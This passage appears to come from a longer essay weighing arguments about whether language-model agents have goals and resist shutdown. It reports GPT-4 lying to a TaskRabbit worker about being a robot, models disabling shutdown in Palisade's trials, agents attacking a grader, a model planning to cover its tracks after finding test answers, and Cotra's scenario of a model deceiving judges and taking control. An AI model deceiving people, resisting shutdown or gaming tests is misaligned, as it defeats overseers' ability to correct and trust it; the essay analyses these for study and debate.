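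He argues that no leading defence establishes the third claim, the one the argument for extinction needs. Neither the theorems nor the informal argument that developers will build misaligned systems establishes it. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but a catastrophic one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care enough about something else to outweigh that concern. The usual examples are much milder and involve simple programs, such as one that was supposed to water tomatoes but put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones.

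Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well for such mistakes to grow that large. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that a model's multiple-choice answers about shutdown are. The July agents could also state the limits of their task correctly, and many broke them anyway.

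Still, Thorstad's main conclusion seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who argues directly from the example of a robot fetching coffee to the end of humanity. It is less of a problem for an advocate who wants developers to test whether their models can be switched off. Thorstad objects that Turner's theorems concern resistance to shutdown and not the pursuit of power over humanity, but the self-preservation argument is only about resistance to shutdown, and an agent can do a great deal of damage without wanting to rule anyone.

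The universal claim does badly on the four questions used for the concessions. It was false when people made it, and it went further than any proof. It led people to expect resistance to shutdown, which some models later showed, but not to expect that most models would usually stop when asked. Russell had the least to withdraw because he had given his more exact argument in the 2019 thread, while advocates who used only the slogan have to explain every machine that shuts down without resisting.

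### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Other advocates exaggerated the evidence. One of the most widely retold stories about a deceptive AI comes from ARC's tests of GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's report on the model described the episode in a few lines, and Joseph Cox covered it for Vice in March 2023. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment, and OpenAI's account ended, "The human then provides the results."

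The evaluators later published the transcript. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers had arranged:

- They gave the model the overall aim of replicating and adapting on its own.
- They told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee.
- They told it to hire a human to open a 2Captcha account.
- They supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it.

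The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what the screen showed.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and wrote a plan to delegate it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a request, and the worker solved the first puzzle without asking any questions.

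At the second puzzle, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it wrote the lie about its eyesight. The worker sent the answer, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before going back to enter it, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker again, so they ended the test.

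Nobody told the model to lie, though it was already using a false name. But the model did not come up with hiring a person or going back to the worker for help with the login.

Early reports both understated and overstated how much the model did on its own. Futurism wrote that the model "was prompted" not to reveal that it was a robot, but that idea came from the model's own reasoning. The AI Incident Database filed the case under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the researchers had set the goal.

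The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, took the story to a much larger audience. In a New York Times essay of September 2024, reprinted in ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), he wrote that GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzles and then asked, "But could it manipulate a human in order to achieve its goal?" He wrote that it then "went on" TaskRabbit and contacted a worker. That autumn he told the story on the talk show *Morning Joe*, adding that the worker "was duped" and that AI could therefore already manipulate people. One of the hosts called it terrifying, and Quanta Magazine reports that the audience gasped when he told it on *The Daily Show*.

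Harari leaves out nearly everything the evaluators did. In his version, GPT-4 fails at a puzzle, thinks of paying somebody to solve it, and finds a website for doing so. He also moves the worker's suspicion to the start, so the lie seems to win all of the help. In fact, the worker had already opened an account and solved a puzzle before becoming suspicious. In the transcript, which had been public since 2023, the evaluators explained that they had helped the model past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond its reach. They left the episode out of their fuller report that year.

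In April 2026, 19 months after the op-ed, Quanta called the story "wildly misleading". That criticism is fair, except that GPT-4 did lie. Harari could have told the story accurately in one sentence: researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person, and it invented a disability when the person asked whether it was a robot. That version is still worrying, and it would have supported equally well his proposal to ban AI that pretends to be human.

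Harari's exaggeration also gave critics an easy target. Quanta opened with his story and drew a much broader conclusion, that current systems show no evidence of a will to survive and that the stories about them are "marketing copy". MerjaPolvinen (2026) quoted this conclusion approvingly on social media. A badly told anecdote about a 2023 test can't establish it, particularly after Palisade's shutdown trials. But a reader who learns that the famous example was misleading will probably be less patient with the next one. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly describes AI doom as a story that the industry itself has imposed, though neither Harari nor the nonprofit that ran the test was selling a model.

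Judged by the four questions, Harari was right that the model lied but wrong about its initiative, so he claimed more than the transcript supported. His prediction that models would deceive people to get things done held up rather well, since an agent invented people in AISI's July 2026 incident, but one heavily assisted test was poor evidence for it. The details of the test were already public, so someone was bound to correct him.

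### The "survival drive"

In October 2025 The Guardian covered an update from Palisade on its shutdown experiments. Slashdot shared the story with its programmer readers under the headline *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*.

Palisade was more cautious than the headline. It said it had no robust explanation for the behaviour and offered several candidates, including "survival behavior", ambiguous instructions, and the last stages of training, which at some companies include safety training. It thought ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation".

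As evidence of survival behaviour, Palisade cited a finding that models resisted shutdown more often when they were told they would never run again. But the other explanations predict this too. If a model has the goal of finishing its maths problems, a permanent shutdown interferes with that goal more than a pause does. If a model is imitating fiction, the threat of permanent shutdown makes the scene much more dramatic. A better test is whether a model still resists when its task no longer gives it a reason to. Gemini did not resist under that condition in Google DeepMind's version of the experiment.

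Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Guardian that he would expect a survival drive in any model whose developers hadn't worked hard to prevent one, because surviving is an important step towards many different goals. That reason may be sound, but it only supports expecting an instrumental subgoal, which disappears when the goal is reached or someone else can reach it better. Calling this a drive claims too much, because a drive in the ordinary sense doesn't go away when the work is done.

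The word "drive" also changed what people argued about. Many Slashdot commenters debated whether software can want, care about or resent anything. One wrongly insisted that in every example the system had been told it was allowed to do what it did. In many runs, the user had asked it to accept shutdown. Another wrote that AI systems can't complete their goals if somebody terminates them and so will "ALWAYS" look for a way round it, which repeats the universal claim. The commenters said much less about how often a plain instruction to stop had worked.

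Critics could also use evolution to answer claims about drives. A Human Progress article contrasted real AI systems with HAL 9000, the film computer that kills to avoid being switched off. It compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people breed the obedient ones. That is a reasonable answer to claims about a survival instinct, but it doesn't address the argument that a model could resist shutdown because it hasn't finished its task, which the article treats separately.

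A drive would persist across a model's tasks, so anyone who took the phrase literally would expect an agent to protect its own run whatever it was doing, and would have been surprised when some of the July agents ended theirs. They might also overlook a more ordinary failure, such as an agent that receives a genuine request to stop but carries on because it has nearly fixed a bug. "Some models interfere with shutdown during some tasks" is a duller description, but it fits both the experiments and the incidents.

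Nobody has shown that a survival drive exists, and the headline that used the phrase went beyond the evidence available at the time. The phrase was also a poor guide to later systems. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, telling models that their task had been cancelled worked best, but this should make no difference to a system that simply wants to stay on. Palisade has little to retract, because it offered survival behaviour as only one possible explanation and said it didn't know the cause.

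## Replies that held up better

In 2022 and 2023, some advocates gave other replies that have needed much less correction. They questioned the steps from "it learned by predicting text" to "it is safe", without claiming that a language model must want to survive.

### What predicting text can teach a model

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. People who say that a language model "only" predicts text usually assume that prediction is easy.

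Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them to get 3,233, but a model predicting what comes after "3,233" has to factor it. With very long primes, the list is still easy to write but extremely hard to predict. Results sections in scientific papers are similar, because the scientist copies down what the experiment showed, while the model has to work out what it would show.

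Training penalises a model for every token it fails to predict, even when no person could have done better. So it keeps rewarding improvement after the model is as good as the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky compared a good enough predictor to an actress playing you, who can guess which mistakes you will make and act them out without being prone to them herself.

In August 2024, Yudkowsky wrote on X that any well-posed problem is "isomorphic to 'predict the next token of the answer'", meaning that you can restate the problem as a prediction task without changing it. Miessler quotes the post in *Transformers Create Shapes of the Universe*.

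If his argument is right, training on human writing does not limit a model to human ability. Models have since passed human level on some mathematics and coding tasks, as Ord pointed out, but only after a lot of training on task success, so they are a poor test of what prediction alone can teach. One reviewer in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because companies were using so many other kinds of training.

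The same reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what these models are, while his examples support only a claim about the task they train on. In the reviewer's view, Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to a narrower claim that was true. Other critics pointed out that you can't infer much from a task's difficulty about how well anyone will do it. One imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. The game is in one sense very hard, because perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program that ignores the code and wins a third of its games hasn't learned anything impressive.

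Yudkowsky's argument also does not address goals. A system could become extremely good at factoring numbers without having any preference about how the factors are used. The argument counters the claim that a text predictor must be stupid, but not the claim that it must be passive.

By 2026 hardly anyone was using a pure text predictor, and the journalist Kelsey Piper based her own reply on that. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she criticised the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper for claiming that AIs write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper put GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with some invented history about a president who resigned under fire. A commercial chatbot answers the question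 because of its post-training. (Piper had asked Claude to find and install GPT-2 for her. It took less than five minutes, while Claude was also rewriting parts of a video game in another tab.)

One of Piper's readers objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader wrote that further training only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all the information in the model comes from the base model.

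The reader is right that a post-trained model still computes a probability for each possible next token. But those probabilities no longer estimate what would come next in an internet document, and a shift in them can matter a great deal. In the watchdog example, training raised the chance that the model would switch off the watchdog from 5% to 97%.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, had already argued philosophically for Piper's conclusion. They hold that a product's function can change if its makers start improving it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed the spray to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers have left the basic product largely unchanged, so on this account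 it is still a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

These advocates also saw why the label mattered. If everyone were convinced that language models merely predict tokens, it would be hard to see why anyone should consider them an existential threat. But a label based on a system's design history is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is. WD-40, for example, loosens a rusty hinge whether or not that counts as its function.

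Scott Alexander answered Piper's reader in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks the reader confused the process that shapes a system with what the resulting system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex. Alexander favours a theory that the brain, too, learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, yet doing the problem doesn't feel like predicting anything.

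He backed this up with research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. The researchers found that Claude tracks its place in the line using spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare quantities. This looks nothing like a table of word frequencies. It is good evidence against inferring a model's inner workings from its training task, as in premise 2 of the objection. But it isn't evidence that the model has goals, because a method of counting characters is not a goal.

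### Characters with goals

An advocate can also suppose, for argument's sake, that a predictor has no goals, and point out that it can still play a character who has them. This reply draws on "Simulators", an essay the pseudonymous writer Janus published on the forum LessWrong on 2 September 2022. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. Generals try to win battles even though the laws of physics favor neither side. Similarly, a villain in a story can try hard to win even though the model writing it would produce his downfall as readily as his triumph. Alexander later explained the idea to a wider audience on Astral Codex Ten.

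Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turned this into a careful account of chatbots. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that says it is thinking of an object hasn't picked one. If you give up, ask for the answer, and then regenerate the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. Many characters are possible at the start, and the conversation narrows them down.

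Shanahan and colleagues explained the Bing chatbot's remark about its own survival as role-play. When a conversation includes a threat, a model may write what a frightened person or an AI in a film would say. In their view there was "no-one at home", but they warned readers not to take much comfort from this, because role-play has real consequences if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account. Someone it tricks into sending money loses that money even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

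They also asked what such a character would try to preserve. It might be the computers the model runs on, every running copy of the model, just the one conversation, or only a saved record from which somebody could restart that conversation later. Russell's robot would preserve whatever it needs to fetch the coffee, but for a role-playing model the answer depends on the story so far.

If this account is right, changing the scene should change the behaviour. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy, where one agent could attack the other and take its supply. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the ordinary instructions, but in 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either wording.

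That result supports the role-play account less than it seems to. The figures match six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 8% of the time. More seriously, it isn't clear which result the account predicted. People often attack each other in games, so if the word "game" had made GPT-4o more aggressive, the account could have explained that too.

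The role-play reply often fits any behavior, because some character would have done whatever the model did. It becomes testable only if someone predicts beforehand which character a scene will evoke and what that character will do. Anthropic's training on stories about well-behaved AIs was a better test, because the researchers deliberately changed the characters in the training data, and blackmail became less frequent.

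The claim that the harm is the same either way also has limits. It holds for a single bank transfer, but a character may disappear when the conversation changes, while a goal that lasted across conversations would still be there the next day. A developer would have to deal with the two differently. The difference is probably smaller for agents that work for days, because an agent that keeps reading its own record of what it has done has a strong cue to stay in character.

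Shanahan and colleagues wrote their account about base models. They thought further training might start to break down the distinction between the model and the characters it plays, though they still considered role-play a useful way to talk about post-trained chatbots. Someone who quotes them today to show that agents have no goals is applying the account to systems it was not written for.

### Training for success

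In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described how a company might turn a predictor into something dangerous. Her imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex in stages:

1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. Alex learns to imitate what people do at a computer.
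3. Magma rewards Alex for doing well at a huge variety of tasks, such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. Some of the rewards come from human judges and some from automatic scores.

Companies have since trained language models in roughly this order. Predicting this didn't take special foresight because, as Cotra said, each technique was already in use.

Cotra's more original argument is that human judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them will sometimes earn a higher reward than honesty. A model that plans well and understands its training will learn to look good to the judges, whether or not it is doing what they want. This does limited damage while Magma keeps Alex in the laboratory. Once the company has released many copies and people can no longer follow what the copies are doing, the surest way for Alex to secure its rewards, or almost anything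 else it wants, is to take control. Cotra also warned that if Magma penalised a failed attempt, Alex might only learn to be more patient.

She thought an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead, this kind of training was enough to produce extremely capable models, and safety efforts stayed basic. She did not think all three assumptions were true, but chose them to show what would happen if nobody took special care.

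Some of this has happened. Models now sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and some agents break rules to succeed. But Cotra wrongly assumed that ordinary safety training would remove every fault the company's testers could find, so that Alex would pass every test until it was strong enough to take over. Real models have been much messier, and testers were still catching them misbehaving in July 2026. She also had Magma keep Alex off the open internet until its release, whereas OpenAI's agents got out during a test. Neither mistake refutes her main argument, because Alex was supposed to be far more capable than any of these models.

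In November 2023 Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), replied to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much and who asked when those who had predicted agents would admit their mistake. He argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that language models were also bad at long tasks, and that this was more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only having a goal in the behavioural sense.

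A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two might go together. Suppose that each step of a task has a 10% chance of going wrong unexpectedly. One system gets back on course after half of these surprises, and another after 98% of them. On a five-step task, the first finishes about 77% of the time and the second about 99%. On a fifty-step task, those rates fall to about 8% and 90%. So a developer who selects for success on long tasks is selecting for systems that get back on course. Soares feared that such a system would treat a person trying to shut it down as another surprise to overcome.

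Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, objected in the comments that Soares was using "want" in two senses. If you ask a model how to achieve something, it will suggest ways around the obstacles, so in a weak sense it already wants that outcome. But you can change what it wants by typing a different request. The case for AI risk depends on wants that people can't change so easily, or can't detect by testing. Christiano also asked for an example of a task that no AI could do without wanting things, and suspected that people would still be writing posts like Soares's after AI had made research ten times faster.

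Another commenter described a system that would separate the two senses. In this example, an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates how promising each hour of work seems. Its trainers reward it for those ratings, never for the project's result. The project as a whole might still reach its goal, but the AI would probably learn to please the person rating the next hour.

These objections weaken Soares's version more than Cotra's. Christiano agreed that more capable systems would probably want things, but he attributed this to training that rewards them across many situations, not to the length of the tasks. We can't tell from the agents of July 2026 who was right, because they could do long tasks and had also been trained extensively on task success.

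*AI 2027* carried the reply forward as a forecast. Alexander, who helped to write it, summarised the argument on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. For about five years, he wrote, people had mocked the story of the paperclip maximiser because language models seemed to have made it obsolete. They only predicted text, and if you told one to imitate a nice assistant, it was nice. *AI 2027* treated this as a temporary reprieve. Companies wanted agents, so they would add training on tasks such as coding and hacking, and that training would give the models goals based on success. Such a model would in some sense want to:

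- succeed at the task in front of it;
- repeat the kinds of action that had brought success before;
- gain abilities that would help it to succeed in general.

Alexander's example of the second is a habit of GPT-5.1. In about 5% of conversations that had nothing to do with arithmetic, it silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. This is more a habit than a goal, but nobody asked for it, and it came from the kind of training that *AI 2027* warned about.

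He called the attack on Hugging Face a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals of this sort. He was judging his own forecast, and he wrote before the outside investigators had published their findings. He assumed the agents were after the answers, but they mainly wanted to learn about the grader. His diagnosis still holds, since they were trying to pass the test either way. It fits less well with the agents that risked or ended their own runs to help others. A system that wants to succeed at its task shouldn't do that, unless it has already given up on the task.

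Alexander left open whether the attack proved Russell right about shutdown. He asked whether the AI would have resisted if OpenAI had been about to switch it off and spoil its score.

### Nobody knows what is inside

The most modest reply is that nobody can say whether a language model has internal goals, so nobody is entitled to premise 2. The basic reason, which Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2023, is that training a model to predict text could produce several kinds of system, including an agent with purposes of its own. If they would all do equally well in training, good training results give you no reason to change your view of which one you have.

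Similarly, Janus cautioned in "Simulators" that the comparison with physics holds only to the extent that training has given the model the aim of prediction and nothing else. Someone who relies on the essay to show that a model has no goals is assuming that training did this, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers know somewhat more today. They worked out how Claude keeps track of its place in a line, although this took a specialist team and is about as simple a task as a language model does. Alexander also describes how Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the model didn't know about it. According to Alexander, the translation showed the model planning how to cover its tracks. He takes this as proof that an AI can knowingly break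 the rules.

He is right about that one occasion if the translation was accurate, but the tool could have described what it found misleadingly. Even an accurate translation wouldn't show whether the model had any aim that lasted beyond the test.

A critic can fairly complain that this reply is too easy. "Nobody knows" was true of language models in 2023, but it gave listeners no idea what to expect from the next one, and an advocate could have kept saying it whatever happened. It also fails to separate goals in the behavioural sense from goals inside the model. You can test for the first kind without looking inside the model, by giving it a task, putting an off switch in the way and watching what it does. In 2023 almost nobody had tried this with a capable agent, so "nobody knows" was a reasonable answer about both kinds. Since Palisade's trials, it has been a reasonable answer only about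 goals inside the model.

### The replies and the concessions compared

The table applies the same four questions to the three concessions and the four replies.

| Claim | True when made? | Within the evidence? | What did it predict? | What had to go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chatbots are harmless | Yes, if it means they can't cause a catastrophe; otherwise doubtful or false | Only the claim about catastrophe | Nothing about later models | The claims about serious harm and worrying tendencies |
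| All the danger lies in future agents | Partly, since agents in 2023 were feeble | The forecast was; the boundary between two kinds of machine wasn't | More dangerous agents, correctly | The boundary |
| A machine protects itself only if told to | Nobody had tested it properly | No | No resistance without an order, wrongly | The word "only" |
| Prediction training doesn't limit a model to human ability | Yes, as a claim about the training task | Yes, apart from Yudkowsky's title | No ceiling at human level; never cleanly tested | The claim about what models are |
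| A predictor can play a character with goals, and do real harm | Yes | Yes, for base models and single acts | Behaviour that changes with the scene; some support | "The harm is the same", as a claim about lasting risk |
| Training for task success will add goals | It was a forecast | It was a reasoned guess | Agents that break rules to succeed, correctly; takeover, untested | The assumption that faults would disappear from tests |
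| Nobody knows whether models have internal goals | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing | Its use as an answer about behaviour |

The claim that nobody knows whether language models have goals has hardly had to change, mostly because it was so vague. Cotra had more to correct because she committed herself to a sequence of events, but a reader who took her seriously in 2022 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who had heard only that the matter was uncertain.

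The forecast that task training would add goals also benefited from vagueness. "Goal" can cover anything from a calculator habit to a plan for world domination, so almost any misbehaviour by an agent will seem to confirm the forecast. It deserves credit for July 2026 because it specified the cause, training on task success, and the kind of behaviour that would result. It would deserve more if it had also specified how often this would happen, or what result would have proved it wrong. If companies had trained agents heavily on difficult tasks for three years and the agents had never broken a rule to succeed, Cotra could have answered that the agents were hiding their goals.

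The replies also work better together than separately. Yudkowsky's argument about prediction doesn't address goals, the role-play account barely addresses how lasting they are, and the argument from task training doesn't explain why a model might still object to being replaced when no task is at stake. An advocate with half an hour could use all of them. In a short conversation, the role-play reply is probably the most useful, because it challenges the critic's conclusion without disputing the premise that a predictor wants nothing.

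### The three concessions, rewritten

Each of the concessions contained something true. The advocates could have kept it by adding a date, a condition and some way of telling when the claim had lapsed. In September 2023, for example, an advocate could have said this about chatbots:

> "GPT-4 and Claude 2 are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Testers who gave them tools found that the models could do only the easiest tasks alone, and they are too unreliable to be much help to someone making a weapon. They may still harm the people who use them, and their bad habits might matter in a stronger model. I'll reassess when the next model comes out. I'll withdraw this claim if a model can copy itself and keep the copy running, or if its developer can't rule out that it would help a beginner make a weapon that kills thousands."

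The last condition was met in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. That model didn't cause a catastrophe either, but the old reassurance had lost some of its support, and anyone repeating it would have needed new evidence for it.

The concession about agents needs to lose its boundary between kinds of machine and gain a threshold:

> "As of spring 2023, an agent built from a language model can't do much damage by itself because it fails at nearly every difficult task, not because language models are inherently safe. If developers start rewarding them for finished tasks, I expect them to get better at working around obstacles, including the ones people put there on purpose. I would stop relying on that weakness once agents can do half of the tasks that take an expert an hour."

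By METR's measurements, the best models had reached about the one-hour level by the spring of 2025. One hour is an arbitrary threshold, and two would have worked as well. With either, people would have known when to revisit the question, whereas a speaker who refers only to "future agents" can postpone it indefinitely.

For the claim about human instructions, most of the repair consists of deleting "only":

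> "The easiest way to picture an AI system resisting shutdown is that someone orders it to protect itself, and someone may well do that. A model might also resist because of its task, its training or the stories it has read. As of mid-2023, language models have talked about resisting shutdown, but I don't know of a good test of what they would do. If a model disables its off switch in a repeatable experiment, and nobody told it to, we'll know that bad orders aren't the whole problem."

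Palisade's first trials with o3 met that condition in May 2025. An advocate who had argued this way would have had nothing to retract and could have cited the trials as the experiment they had been waiting for.

The same form suits reassurances that are true now. In October 2026 Biyani and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always stopped work on programming tasks when they could verify by signature that the request came from their operator. An advocate can say so without conceding anything in principle, as long as they name the models, the month and the signature check. The claim would need new evidence to cover a new model, much longer tasks, or agents that take instructions from one another, as some did in July.
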